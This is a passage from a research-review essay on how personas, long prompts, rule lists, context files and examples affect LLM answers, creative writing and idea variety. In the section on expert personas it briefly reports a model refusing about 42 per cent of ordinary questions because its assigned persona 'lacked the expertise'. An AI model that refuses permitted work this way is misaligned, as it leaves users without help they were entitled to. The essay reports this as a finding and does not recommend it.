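The measured correlations between personas' errors are high. Coburn, Sanner and Silver (2026), in *Social Chain of Thought*, ran panels of simulated medical specialists on a single model and found that changing the persona lowered the correlation only from 0.69 to 0.65. With the 30 per cent miss rate, that lowers the chance that both readings miss a problem from 23.5 to 22.6 per cent, so a new persona would be barely better than a second reading by the old one. Among Ji's sceptic, advocate and expert, the correlations ran from 0.52 to 0.86. Ji also tried rewriting the personas'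 prompts, and 49 of 120 test items stayed wrong under every version, though some of those items might be too hard for any model.

Coburn and colleagues had a panel of five specialist personas propose diagnoses for short case descriptions, challenge one another and vote on a final list. With every model except the smallest, the panel's list included 4 to 12 percentage points more of the correct diagnoses than the list the model produced alone. Sampling one model 35 times per case did not reproduce the gain.

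I think the task explains most of the difference. Ji's panel had to reach a verdict, and a majority that shares an error will outvote whoever is right. A list of diagnoses can benefit from a possibility that only one specialist raises. Questions for a writer are more like the list, because only one daemon needs to notice a flaw, and the writer decides whether it matters.

Adding personas catches more problems but gives the writer more comments to read. Wu (2026), in *Can AI Review Improve Paper Drafting?*, ran panels of simulated reviewers on 20 computer architecture papers and compared their comments with those of the human reviewers. Four personas caught 72 per cent of the human reviewers' concerns and ten caught 85 per cent. The number of comments per paper rose from 38 to 94, and those matching no human concern rose from 9 to 29. Much of the rest was repetition, as the 94 comments made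 about 29 distinct points. Wu did not test ten runs of one persona, so the extra coverage may come more from asking ten times than from using different personas. The model that wrote the comments also judged whether they matched the human concerns, and it counted partial matches.

Well-chosen personas can sometimes make errors less alike. In *Multiperspectivity as a Resource for Narrative Similarity Prediction* (2026), errors had a correlation of 0.39 in a group of personas that included feminist literary critics, compared with 0.46 in a group of lay readers. Members of the first group were generally less accurate individually, but their majority vote was more accurate.

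The obvious remedy is to use different models, which helps more in some tasks than in others. *The Interaction Tax* (2026) reports little or no positive correlation between different models' results on three of four tasks, and a moderate correlation on the fourth, a travelling-salesman problem. But *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that on one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. More accurate models had more errors in common, even when they came from different companies. A writer who replaces a weak critic with a second strong model may therefore gain less independence than she expects.

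Shared errors are also persuasive. *Beyond the Monolithic Interface* cites an experiment by Song and colleagues in which groups of AI agents shifted people's opinions on contested topics, and larger groups shifted them further. Five daemons that all accept the councillor's story about the shops could make the woman more confident in it than one would, without adding any evidence. Ji suggests that reliable gains may require different models or different evidence. For the high street, Appleton's evidence-fetching daemon would help more than a fourth critic, provided it found the next town's actual sales figures.

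## Whether expert personas make answers better

Unlike a simulated critic, which can ask a useful question without knowing the answer, a persona that answers questions has to be right. Many people open their prompts with a line such as "You are a world-class physicist" in the hope of getting more accurate answers. *Playing Pretend* (Basil, Shapiro and colleagues, 2025) notes that guides from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI have all suggested lines like this. The reasoning is that experts are more often correct, so a model writing as an expert should be too. Researchers test this by giving a model the same questions with and without the persona.

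### Questions with one right answer

In 2024, Zheng and colleagues tested 162 personas on models from four families. According to Kassis's summary in *mimeo* (2026), adding a persona to the system prompt did not reliably improve accuracy, and most of the differences looked like noise.

Basil and colleagues used harder questions and six later models: GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, o3-mini, o4-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Flash. One test, GPQA Diamond, has 198 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. People with a PhD in the relevant field get 65 per cent of them right, and skilled outsiders with full web access get 34 per cent. The other test had 300 questions on engineering, law and chemistry from MMLU-Pro, with ten options each. Every model answered every question 25 times under each prompt.

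On GPQA Diamond, no expert persona reliably beat the plain prompt in any model, and matching the expert to the subject did not help. On MMLU-Pro, expert personas brought no significant gain in five of the six models. The exception was Gemini 2.0 Flash, which scored, for example, 8.9 percentage points higher when told it was an engineering expert. Basil and colleagues suspect a quirk of that model. The other notable gain came from Gemini 2.5 Flash, which scored 9.8 points higher on GPQA Diamond when told it was a young child who sometimes mixes things up. Expertise can't explain that gain, which supports their suspicion.

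Ignorant personas more often lowered accuracy. Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's magazine, reports that a toddler persona did so in four of the six models. This uneven result fits janus's point that a model can play characters of any skill level up to its own. An expert persona can also cause problems if it comes from the wrong field. Given such a persona, Gemini 2.5 Flash refused to answer in about 42 per cent of trials, usually on the grounds that it lacked the expertise.

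Luz de Araujo, Röttger and colleagues (2025) tested a wider range of tasks in *Principled Personas*. They tried nine open models, with 2 to 72 billion parameters, on 27 tasks in factual knowledge, reasoning and mathematics. Some personas were broad, such as an expert in history. A model wrote others to suit each question, some as narrow as an expert in Minoan civilisation. Depending on the model and the type of expert, personas helped or made no significant difference in 78 to 100 per cent of tasks. Narrower experts did slightly better, with each step from broad to focused to niche adding about 0.8 percentage points. But niche experts hurt Gemma-2-27b in 22 per cent of tasks, twice as many as they helped.

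More surprisingly, details that should not matter sometimes lowered the models' scores. The researchers told the models that they had a certain name, such as Gustavo or Yumi, or a favourite colour. For each task, they compared the worst-performing name or colour with no persona at all. The difference was significant in 14 to 59 per cent of tasks, and the largest drops were almost 30 points.

That figure is among the worst results from 4,374 combinations of 18 attributes (12 names and 6 colours), 9 models and 27 tasks. Picking the worst name also exaggerates the typical effect. If names made no difference, and each had a 2.5 per cent chance of looking significantly harmful by luck, at least one of the 12 would look harmful about 26 per cent of the time (1 − 0.975^12), assuming independence. But a regression across all the models and tasks also found that names and colours lowered accuracy,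 so luck isn't the whole explanation. Larger models were no more robust to these attributes. Telling a model to ignore irrelevant attributes helped only models with at least 70 billion parameters.

This is a reason to leave biographical details out of a megaprompt's persona when it will be used to answer factual questions. The study did not test fiction, where a character's name and tastes are relevant.

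### A dispute over one test

Two studies from 2026 reach nearly opposite conclusions using the same test, MMLU, which asks four-option questions in 57 subjects. In *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy*, Hu, Rostami and Thomason (2026) advise against using any persona for factual recall. Accuracy was 71.6 per cent without a persona, 68.0 per cent with one of about five tokens, such as "You are a mathematician", and 66.3 per cent with one of about 150 tokens.

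*Cognitive Enhancement* (Zhuang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) reports small gains from role prompts, at least in larger models. With a role prompt, Qwen3-32B rose from 84.1 to 85.6 per cent on MMLU, and from 83.4 to 85.2 on a related test, MMLU-Redux. The smaller Qwen3-4B gained nothing on either. Zhuang and colleagues suggest that a role helps only when the model has a good grasp of what the expert it is asked to play would know.

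Model size may explain part of the disagreement, since Hu and colleagues mostly tested models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Their scoring method may explain more. They compared the probabilities the model gave to the letters A, B, C and D and counted the highest as its choice, instead of having it write an answer. With personas, Llama-3.1-8B's score on the social science questions fell from 77.3 to 21.8 per cent. A model that had lost its knowledge would still get about 25 per cent by guessing, so the persona probably disturbed the choice of letter. The drop is therefore weak evidence of what the model would have written to someone who asked it a question.

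The gains that Zhuang and colleagues report also vary with the language of the prompt. When they translated the role prompt into other languages, Qwen3-32B's score on MMLU-Redux ranged from 83.4 per cent with the Chinese version to 85.8 per cent with the Japanese. This 2.4-point range is wider than the 1.8-point gain from adding a role in English, so the wording of the prompt mattered at least as much as the expert it described.

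A model given an expert persona can also fail at a skill the persona describes. Hu and colleagues' longest mathematician persona describes someone who double-checks every arithmetic operation. In one example, Mistral-7B was asked for the probability of rolling a total of at least 3 with two dice. Without a persona, it correctly answered 35/36, since only a pair of ones gives less than 3. With a mathematician persona, it counted nine such outcomes.

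### Depth bought with clarity

Multiple-choice tests measure only whether an answer is correct. Someone asking for advice may also care how thorough, cautious or readable the answer is, and personas affect these qualities much more clearly.

Hu and colleagues tested expert personas on MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-part questions in eight categories. Another model, Qwen3-32B, rated the answers out of 10. Long expert personas raised ratings in five categories: writing, role-play, reasoning, science and extracting information from text. The largest gain was 0.65 points, for extraction. Ratings fell by the same amount for coding and slightly for mathematics and the humanities.

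Each category has only ten questions, so one answer that drops from 9 to 1.5, as the dice answer did, can lower the category's average by 0.75. The pattern also varied between models. Across all eight categories, personas matched to the task raised Llama-3.1-8B's average from 7.23 to 7.46 but cut Mistral-7B's from 8.74 to 7.16.

Xiao, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger test in *When Does Persona Prompting Actually Help?*. They wrote 1,140 open-ended questions covering 38 expert roles in medicine, psychology, finance, law, science and technology. Some asked for advice, such as whether to worry about three days of chest pain that gets worse on the stairs. Others asked for an explanation, such as how raising interest rates brings down inflation. GPT-4o mini answered each question under four conditions, and Claude Haiku 4.5 rated the answers from 1 to 5 on six qualities without being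 told which prompt produced them.

The table shows three of the four conditions. One had no role, and another had a short line such as "You are an expert economist". In the third, software shortlisted role prompts that resembled the question, and a separate model picked the most suitable one. The fourth used the closest match without having a model choose from a shortlist, and it had the lowest average.

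| Quality (out of 5) | No role | Short expert line | Selected role prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 4.054 | 4.052 | 4.005 |
| Depth of expertise | 3.638 | 3.823 | 3.923 |
| Relevance | 4.749 | 4.728 | 4.780 |
| Safety | 4.693 | 4.626 | 4.809 |
| Clarity | 4.896 | 4.716 | 4.550 |
| Correctness on time-sensitive points | 3.952 | 3.957 | 3.911 |
| Reported average | 4.390 | 4.373 | 4.382 |

The selected role changed individual qualities even though the average in the bottom row barely moved, from 4.390 to 4.382. Depth rose by 0.285 and clarity fell by 0.346. Across all six qualities, the gains total 0.432 and the losses 0.436, so they almost exactly cancel.

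An equal-weighted average treats a point of clarity as worth the same as a point of depth, which few readers would accept for every purpose. Suppose a reader cares only about these two qualities and gives depth a weight of *w*. The selected role changes the value of the answer to her by

0.285 × *w* − 0.346 × (1 − *w*)

This is positive when *w* is above about 0.55. A doctor reading about an unfamiliar drug might well have a *w* above that, while a patient reading the same answer might well have one below it.

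The short expert line is a better trade-off than the selected role, with about two-thirds of the gain in depth and about half the loss in clarity. Xiao and colleagues wrote the longer prompts to encourage specialist framing and professional terminology, which probably explains some of the difference. Adding a request for plain language to a persona prompt might preserve more clarity, but they did not test this.

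The average also depends on the mix of questions. The selected role beat no role by 0.027 on the 850 requests for advice, but lost by 0.116 on the 284 requests for an explanation. Because three-quarters of the questions asked for advice, the overall difference was only 0.008 in favour of no role. With equal numbers of each, it would have been about 0.045. The selected role did best in medicine and psychology, where a cautious, structured answer is often part of what the person needs. Answering without a role did best in the other four fields.

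These results explain much of the apparent conflict between studies. Basil and colleagues counted correct multiple-choice answers, and extra depth or a professional manner doesn't make a wrong choice correct. Most studies that found gains had a judge rate prose, where manner affects the rating. Even in Xiao and colleagues' results, accuracy barely changed.

A single flattering adjective can affect ratings of prose too. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) compared prompts ending in "You are a world-class essayist", or the equivalent for another task, with prompts that said "skilled" instead. The "world-class" version won 61.2 per cent of comparisons overall. Its share was 74.4 per cent for essays and 54.4 per cent for translations, where the result was compatible with no effect. Both versions named the same occupation, so the gain can't come from the model taking on a new field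 of expertise. Telling the models to make an effort also improved their work on all four tasks, and "world-class" may be another way of asking for effort.

### Tests on newer models

Most of the models in these studies are well behind those of late 2026. Ji, Lee and colleagues (2026) included more recent ones in *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution*, including GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash. They searched logs of real chatbot conversations for requests in which the user had assigned a role, then made a second version of each request without it. To both versions they added the same rules that a program could check, such as writing exactly eight sentences or ending with a set phrase. A simulated user then continued each conversation for up to five turns.

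The table gives the results for five of the eight models. A judge model rated depth from 1 to 5. The last two columns show how often each model followed all the added rules.

| Model | Depth, no role | Depth, role | Rules obeyed, no role | Rules obeyed, role |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 3.45 | 3.83 | 78.4% | 58.3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 3.28 | 3.80 | 89.4% | 60.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.26 | 3.25 | 74.9% | 58.0% |
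| Qwen3.5-397B | 3.24 | 4.20 | 84.5% | 55.6% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 1.99 | 2.04 | 89.0% | 58.9% |

Depth rose clearly in six of the eight models, so the effect was not limited to the older ones. In one case, a user wanted Python code to predict sepsis in patients with brain and spinal injuries. Without a persona, the answer described a generic procedure. Adding "as a data scientist" produced an answer that addressed the shortage of septic patients in the data and included a warning that giving fluids aggressively, a standard treatment for sepsis, can be dangerous after a brain injury. The depth rating rose from 1.0 to 4.2.

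An expert persona did not add depth to Claude Sonnet 4.6's answers, and it lowered their ratings for correctness and for being complete and usable. A persona that improves one company's model may therefore not improve another's.

Every model broke the added rules more often when it had a role, by 17 to 30 percentage points. Longer answers don't explain the increase, which barely changed after adjusting for length. The increase was larger for rules about an answer's content than for rules about its format. Many megaprompts combine a persona with a list of bans, and these results suggest that the persona may make the bans less effective. A writer whose model breaks a ban could try removing the persona before rewriting the ban.

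Roles also led most of the models to include slightly more statistics, institutions and citations without support. This effect disappeared after adjustment for length. In a sample of such failures from the largest Qwen model, about a third were unsupported statistics.

### A persona several pages long

The personas so far run from a few words to a paragraph, so they are a poor guide to megaprompts. Kassis tested longer ones. His tool, mimeo, collects a named person's public essays, talks and interviews, checks quotations against the sources, and writes a profile several pages long. He used it to write profiles of four AI researchers, Andrej Karpathy, Richard Sutton, Kaiming He and Jeff Dean. He then tested Claude Sonnet 5 with one of these profiles, a profile of similar length that another model had written from memory, a one-line persona, or no persona.

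Claude found 94 to 97 per cent of the 21 faults planted across four engineering tasks in every condition. It did about as well in every condition on 16 further decisions that called for one of the researchers' principles. The long profiles therefore didn't cause a large loss on the engineering tasks, but both tests were too easy to reveal a gain. Kassis suggests testing cases where the expert's known view differs from what the model would recommend on its own.

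The profiles did change how the answers sounded, at least when the prompt contained little else. Judges guessed which of the four researchers had inspired each answer, so they would be right 25 per cent of the time by chance. On short, open requests such as planning a research agenda, they recognised the researcher behind a mimeo profile in 63 to 92 per cent of answers. Attaching about 7,000 characters of background material lowered recognition by 23 percentage points on average. On the engineering tasks, recognition was only 25 to 31 per cent. Adding a long draft or reference document to a session will therefore probably weaken the persona's effect.

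The clearest benefit came from the source material. Claude was asked 20 questions about obscure things the researchers had said, and it got all 20 right with a mimeo profile and at most 10 without sources. Kassis took the questions from material the profiles were built on, so a perfect score was nearly guaranteed. But a keyword search of the same documents gave 15 to 17 correct answers, so most of the benefit came from having the text rather than the persona.

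Personas without sources sometimes made the answers worse. On the same questions, they led Claude to attribute the wrong position to the researcher in 1 to 4 of the 20 answers, depending on the persona and the grader. Without a persona, Claude never did this, and instead admitted ignorance or gave an incomplete answer. For example, when asked what He considers the most important discovery in deep learning, both unsourced personas named residual connections, the technique he is famous for. His documented answer was that what a network learns on one task can transfer to others. The numbers are small, but all four graders saw the same pattern. A writer who wants a real thinker's opinion is safer giving the model a few pages of that person's work than telling it to impersonate them.

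### How far to trust an AI judge

Nearly all the evidence that personas improve prose comes from ratings by other models. These judges are cheap and consistent enough to rate thousands of answers, and for some qualities they agree well with people. Ji and colleagues had three people score 100 pairs of answers using the same checklists as their judge model. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, the judge's agreement with each person was between 0.60 and 0.70, and the people's agreement with one another was 0.62.

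Agreement was high for depth and low for style. Ji and colleagues also had models from three other companies rescore 200 pairs. The new scores confirmed that roles increased depth, but they conflicted on whether roles made answers more or less correct. An answer that all the models rate as more expert may therefore be no more accurate, which is a serious problem for a user who chose the persona because she could not judge the subject herself.

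Judges also disagree when there is no checklist or answer key. Four models compared Claude's advice with and without a mimeo profile. Anthropic's model preferred the advice given with the profile 23 per cent of the time and OpenAI's 17 per cent, while the other two preferred it 50 and 61 per cent of the time. A study that used only one of these judges could have reported that the profile did harm, made no difference or helped a little. Xiao and colleagues used only one judge, so other judges, preferably people, should check the trade-off they found between depth and clarity. Their role prompts also produced longer answers, which AI judges are known to favour.

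A judge can reward habits that a writer is trying to drop. One of Hu and colleagues' examples was an email asking a supervisor for feedback on a financial report. The plain version made the request in two sentences, which many supervisors would prefer, and scored 7 out of 10. The professional writer persona's version scored 9 after adding a subject line, a hope that the email found the supervisor well, and a list of three things to comment on.

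In cyborgism, the judgment of the person steering the model matters most, so she can test a persona herself. Someone else prepares ten pairs of answers to the kinds of request she usually makes. Each pair has one answer written with the persona and one without, unlabelled and in random order, and she picks the one she prefers. If the persona makes no difference to her, there is only about a 1 per cent chance that she will pick its answer in nine or more pairs. The test measures her taste, so for factual work she still has to check which answers are true.

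## What longer prompts do to instructions and creative writing

A persona usually takes up only a few lines of a megaprompt. Most of the length comes from instructions, background text and examples. Researchers have mostly tested these separately, which helps because a prompt can have both too many rules and too little background.

### How many rules a model can follow

Suppose a prompt contains 50 rules, and the model follows each one 98 per cent of the time, independently of the others. The chance that a reply follows all 50 is 0.98^50, or about 36 per cent. To get all 50 right in nine replies out of ten, the model would have to follow each rule 99.8 per cent of the time. Replies break only one rule on average, though. A novelist can often fix that in a few seconds, but a program that reads the model's output may fail completely because of it.

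Real rules vary in difficulty. *When Instructions Multiply* (2025) reports that GPT-4o, given one rule at a time, avoided forbidden words in 95 per cent of replies but met a specific character count in only 62 per cent. If one of the 50 rules is as hard as the character count, the chance of following all of them in a reply drops from 36 to 23 per cent.

Models also follow each rule less reliably as the list grows. For *Prompt Design at Scale*, Eliav (2026) had five models write short essays under 10 to 160 rules and used a program to check whether they complied. Five of the rules governed the essay's form, such as its length and closing sentence, and the others required or banned particular words. Claude Sonnet 5 obeyed every rule in 94 per cent of essays with 10 rules, 75 per cent with 20, 24 per cent with 40 and none with 80. With 80 rules, the other models each obeyed every rule in 2 per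 cent of essays or fewer.

Assuming independence, Sonnet 5's scores imply that it followed each rule 99.4 per cent of the time when given 10 rules and 96.5 per cent when given 40. Had it stayed as reliable as it was with 10, it would have written a perfect essay 77 per cent of the time with 40. The real decline in reliability was probably steeper, because the longer lists contained a smaller share of the difficult rules about form.

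The best-known test of this kind, IFScale, uses only one type of rule. In *How Many Instructions Can LLMs Follow at Once?*, Jaroslawicz, Whiting and colleagues (2025) asked 20 models to write a business report that included every word on a list of up to 500. When the list had 500 words, even the best model included only 68 per cent. A later analysis of the same data, *Curating Always-Loaded Context for LLM Agents* (2026), reports that the weakest included 7 per cent.

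Those scores are now well out of date. Arize, a company that sells monitoring software for AI systems, repeated the test in *Models got an order of magnitude better at following instructions* (2026). The newer models did so well on 500 words that Arize had to lengthen the list. GPT-5.5 included 99 per cent of 5,000 words, while DeepSeek V4 Pro missed nearly half of 2,000. Arize concluded that developers can now put very long, detailed instructions in a single file and expect a model to follow them.

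This is too optimistic, because the same GPT-5.5 struggles with a handful of mixed rules. *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (Vasileva, 2026) tested 15 models on up to 12 rules at a time, drawn from 36 kinds. One prompt might ask for an essay with exactly three paragraphs, no word longer than eight letters and no letter "e". GPT-5.5 did best, but once a prompt had seven rules, it followed all of them less than half the time.

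A model can satisfy a rule to include the word "revenue" by using it once, but a limit on word length applies to every word it writes. Vasileva found that as the list of rules grew, rules about structure lost reliability twice as fast as rules about vocabulary. Rules against using a particular letter were among the few that lost little reliability. A megaprompt can therefore probably include a long list of banned words, but far fewer rules about the structure of sentences and paragraphs.

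Vasileva also found that failures were nearly independent, as the 50-rule example assumes. With eight rules, the models followed each one 41 per cent of the time on average and all eight 5.7 per cent of the time. If every model had followed each rule 41 per cent of the time, independent failures would have left less than 0.1 per cent of replies perfect. But the models differed greatly in ability, and the strong ones probably account for most of the perfect replies.

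Asking the model to plan first made no difference. Having it correct its own work, or taking the best of five attempts, let it handle only one or two more rules. Repeating the rules looks more promising. *Instruction Capacity* (Kutomanov, 2026) reviews a test called MMMT-IF, in which requirements accumulated over conversations of up to 20 turns. When all of them were restated at the end of the input, the share that models followed rose by 22 percentage points. A writer who cares most about two rules could include them in the megaprompt and repeat them in her latest message.

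Moving a rule up the list is less likely to help. Jaroslawicz and colleagues found a bias towards earlier instructions, but according to Kutomanov this bias was strongest at 150 to 200 rules and almost absent in short lists. *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* (2026) found no detectable effect of a rule's position, though the study could have missed a small one. Eliav found that moving the rules from the system prompt to the user's message helped two models, hurt two and made no clear difference to Sonnet 5.

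Users may also not notice how often a model breaks their rules. Kutomanov cites a study by Harada and colleagues in which an AI judge scored compliance with ten instructions at 66 per cent, while a program scored it at 21 per cent. Checking the output directly, for example by counting paragraphs, is safer than asking a chatbot whether it followed the instructions.

### Background that the model may not need

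Longer prompts usually contain more rules, so it is hard to tell whether length alone does any harm. *AGENTIF* (2025) tested instructions for AI agents that averaged 1,723 words, about the length of a substantial megaprompt, and about 12 requirements. Models generally did worse as either the length or the number of requirements increased. These results can't separate the effect of length from that of the number of requirements, and longer instructions may also come with harder tasks.

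Eliav's second experiment varied the amount of background text and kept the questions simple. A program generated an encyclopedia of an invented universe, with 8,780 named star systems, guilds and creatures, and the models had to find single facts in it. With up to about 64,000 tokens of text, every model was right at least 98 per cent of the time. At about 512,000 tokens, Gemini Flash scored at least 93 per cent, while Sonnet 5 scored between 67 and 87 per cent, depending on the text's format.

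NoLiMa, an older test that Kutomanov describes, produced much worse results. Its questions share no key words with the passage containing the answer. With 32,000 tokens of text, 11 of 13 models scored less than half of what they scored on short texts. Those models were older, but the task was also harder. A model can find the star of a named system by looking for the name, but in NoLiMa it has to recognise that a passage is relevant without a shared key word to look for.

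One Claude user's prompt contains 24,000 words of notes, or roughly 32,000 tokens. At that length, a current model should easily find a name or date in the notes, but it might still fail to apply a remark about the user's taste to a story that never mentions the subject of the remark.

Finding the background is also not enough if the task doesn't require it. The best evidence comes from programming, where developers often give coding agents an AGENTS.md file with an overview of the project and instructions for working on it. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) tested four agents on 138 tasks from 12 projects whose developers had written such files, which averaged 641 words. The agents attempted each task with the developers' file, with an AI-written one, and with neither.

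The developers' files raised the success rate by 2.4 per cent on average and the AI-written files lowered it by 2 per cent, but both changes could easily be chance. The AI-written files increased costs by 23 per cent, and the developers' files by up to 19 per cent. The agents followed the instructions. They used a tool called uv 1.6 times per task if the file mentioned it, and almost never otherwise. They also ran more tests and read more files, but overviews of the project did not help them reach the relevant code sooner. Gloaguen and colleagues recommend including only what an agent can't learn from the project's existing documentation.

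Khatri (2026), in *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?*, found no clear effect on success either. Claude passed the tests in 53 per cent of runs without a context file and 56 per cent with one, while OpenAI's Codex passed in 59 per cent without and 57 per cent with. With only 17 tasks, the study would have missed a 30-point improvement more than 40 per cent of the time. Khatri also examined the near misses and found that the agents had usually failed through poor design or a programming error, which no fact about the project would have prevented.

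A warning in one project's file that the full set of tests took more than 20 minutes did seem to help. With the warning, Claude ran the full set 2.4 times per attempt instead of 3.7, and finished in about a quarter less time. This result comes from only five tasks, but the warning is a good example of background worth including, because an agent would otherwise have to waste 20 minutes to learn it.

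Including a chronology of an unpublished novel in the prompt should help a chatbot far more than a project overview helps a coding agent, because the agent can read the project itself and the chatbot can't look up the plot. A page explaining how suspense works probably gives the chatbot no new information.

### Twenty examples against a whole body of work

Many writers add samples of prose to their prompts because they can't fully describe the style they want. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) reports the largest blind test of this approach. Twenty-eight writers, nearly all from leading American graduate programmes in creative writing, wrote passages of up to 450 words in the style of 50 acclaimed authors. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro received the same prompts.

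Each prompt contained 20 excerpts from an author's work, a description of the author's style and a detailed outline of the passage. The prompt for Ottessa Moshfegh asked for a narrator who records the news on September 11 and keeps rewatching the footage.

The researchers also fine-tuned GPT-4o (trained it further) on the complete works of 30 living authors, making a separate version for each author. These versions needed only a short prompt with the author's name and the outline. Readers then compared AI and human passages without knowing which was which. The table shows how often they chose the AI's.

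| Readers and question | Prompted AI | Fine-tuned AI |
|---|---|---|
| Trained writers: closer to the author's style | 29% | 74% |
| Trained writers: better written | 27% | 58% |
| General readers: closer to the author's style | 51% | 80% |
| General readers: better written | 57% | 70% |

The percentages for prompted AI are conversions from odds ratios. Chakrabarty and colleagues divide the odds of a reader choosing the AI passage by the odds of choosing the human one. If *p* is the AI's share of choices, that gives

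odds ratio = (*p* / (1 − *p*))²

Squaring the odds makes the results sound more dramatic than they are. Trained writers preferred the style of the fine-tuned AI's passages by slightly less than three to one, but the odds ratio is 8.16.

In *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, 2026), trained writers clearly preferred human passages to prompted AI writing, while the 516 general readers slightly preferred the AI's. In explaining their preferences, general readers mostly mentioned clarity and flow, while the writers discussed narrative voice, imagery and sentence structure. A novelist who tests a megaprompt on friends could therefore get a very different verdict from the one an editor would give.

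The training data was on average 583 times as long as the prompts, but its size may not explain the improvement, because authors with larger bodies of work did not get better imitations. Fine-tuning also removed habits that the examples in the prompt had left in place. A program for detecting AI text flagged 97 per cent of the prompted passages and only 3 per cent of the fine-tuned ones. Clichés partly explained why the trained writers disliked the flagged text. Fine-tuning cost a median of $81 per author, so it is a realistic alternative for a writer who has written several books, if a company will fine-tune a good enough model for her.

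The researchers did not test the three original models without the 20 excerpts, so the results don't show how much the excerpts helped, only that 20 excerpts and a description were not enough to satisfy trained readers. The models date from 2024, and newer ones may be better at picking up a style from examples. It is also uncertain how much adding more excerpts would help. In Bigelow and colleagues' yes-or-no tests, the effect of further examples eventually levelled off, but prose style is much harder to convey than a yes or a no.

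### Prompts and the range of ideas

Examples in a prompt can make ideas less varied as well as guide their style. *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* (Terwiesch, Meincke and colleagues, 2026) measured the average similarity between ideas for products that would cost students less than $50, on a scale where 1 means identical. Students' ideas scored 0.22 and GPT-4's scored 0.41. Adding example ideas to GPT-4's prompt raised its score to 0.43, which means its ideas became slightly less varied.

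Further tests with GPT-4o varied the material added to each session's prompt. Each session received a randomly chosen persona, such as a nursing student who works nights; a constraint, such as a product that folds flat to fit in an envelope; or a Shakespeare sonnet. Personas and constraints made the ideas clearly more varied, while the sonnets had a much smaller effect. Extra text evidently adds more variety when the model can use it in the task.

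Personas don't always have this effect. Terwiesch and colleagues also analysed business ideas from an earlier study by Boussioux and colleagues, in which random personas were associated with more similar ideas. For one set, similarity rose from 0.47 to 0.56.

The measure may partly explain this, because it responds to wording as well as meaning. Deng, Brucks and Toubia (2026), in *A Cognitive Framework for Idea Diversity in Large Language Models*, point out that it gives a smart kettlebell and a smart jump rope a similarity of 0.71. They instead classified fitness products by type of exercise, the need they met and the form they took. Ten ideas each from 99 people covered 208 combinations of these categories, while GPT-4o covered 89 in 99 separate sessions. With a different fitness entrepreneur as the persona in each session, it covered 164. When the personas were ordinary people, such as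 a retired politician who had campaigned for library funding, it matched the human total.

This gain came from using 99 personas. Within a session, a persona made the ten ideas more alike, because they all came from the same point of view. A megaprompt with one fixed character is therefore likely to narrow a writer's options over time, even if its first suggestion is unusual. A writer would do better to switch between several short personas. Deng and colleagues got the widest range of ideas, wider than the human range, by also having the model list ten short titles and revise them to be more different before developing them.

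Newer models may need this help more. Without a persona, the first ideas from ten sessions covered an average of 8.7 categories for GPT-4o and 4.2 for GPT-5.6 Sol. The average for people was 14.3.

A wider range does not guarantee better ideas. Terwiesch and colleagues asked potential customers what they would buy. GPT-4's ideas were more similar to one another than the students' were, but they were seven times as likely to rank in the top tenth.

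### Gwern's case for a long writing prompt

In *Towards Better LLM Creative Writing* (2025), Gwern argues that a general writing prompt could now be very long, because models accept long inputs and companies charge less for stored text. His prompt would contain a complete style manual, many anti-examples from several kinds of writing, sample questions and answers about the author, and instructions for generating ideas systematically. He expects that such a prompt could produce a "truly powerful chatbot assistant persona" with the largest new models.

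Gwern argues from experience, and the experiments support some parts of his plan better than others. His instructions for generating ideas resemble the list-and-revise method that worked for Deng and colleagues. A complete style manual is riskier because it would contain many rules of the kind that models follow least reliably when combined. Trained readers were not impressed by what models wrote when given 20 excerpts as examples, but those prompts had no anti-examples to show which habits to avoid. Each model also wrote only one passage per author, while Gwern generates many versions, ranks them and keeps the best.

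*HoWToBench* (2026), a writing benchmark, found that longer inputs were associated with lower scores on open-ended tasks. This is weak evidence against long prompts, because harder assignments may need longer instructions.

No controlled study seems to have tested the megaprompts of thousands of words that people in this community write. Chakrabarty and colleagues came closest with prompts that included 20 excerpts, which probably run to a few thousand words. But they compared the results with human writing and fine-tuned models, not with what the same models wrote from a shorter prompt. Kassis tested profiles of AI researchers that were several pages long, but mainly on engineering and advice.

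A proper test would give one model the same 50 writing tasks with each of three prompts: the megaprompt, a version of about 50 words written by the same person in a few minutes, and a text with the megaprompt's length and layout but an irrelevant subject, such as boiler maintenance. If the boiler text improved the stories as much as the megaprompt did, the improvement could not be due to the writer's rules and examples. Replacing the boiler text with another writer's megaprompt would show whether the personal details matter.

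The model should write several stories for each task under each prompt, so that researchers can measure variety as well as quality. Nobody should select or edit the stories. Readers would compare them in pairs without knowing which prompt produced each one. The researchers should report results for trained and general readers separately, and include the megaprompt's author as a third kind of reader, since the prompt is meant to suit her taste. Each group would need to make about 200 independent comparisons to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a 60–40 preference, and more if the same readers or stories appear repeatedly.

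## Whether people with models do better than either alone

A clean test of a megaprompt has to stop people from selecting or editing what the model writes, but cyborgism relies on that selecting and editing. It predicts that a person steering a model will do better work than either the person or the model alone.

Many studies check only whether a person with a model does better than the person alone, which is easier than beating the model too. A student with a chatbot will probably write a better French letter than the same student without one. But if the chatbot alone would have written a better letter still, the student's changes made it worse. In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) call it "augmentation" when the pair beats the person alone, and "synergy" when the pair beats both the person alone and the AI alone.

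### The stages argument

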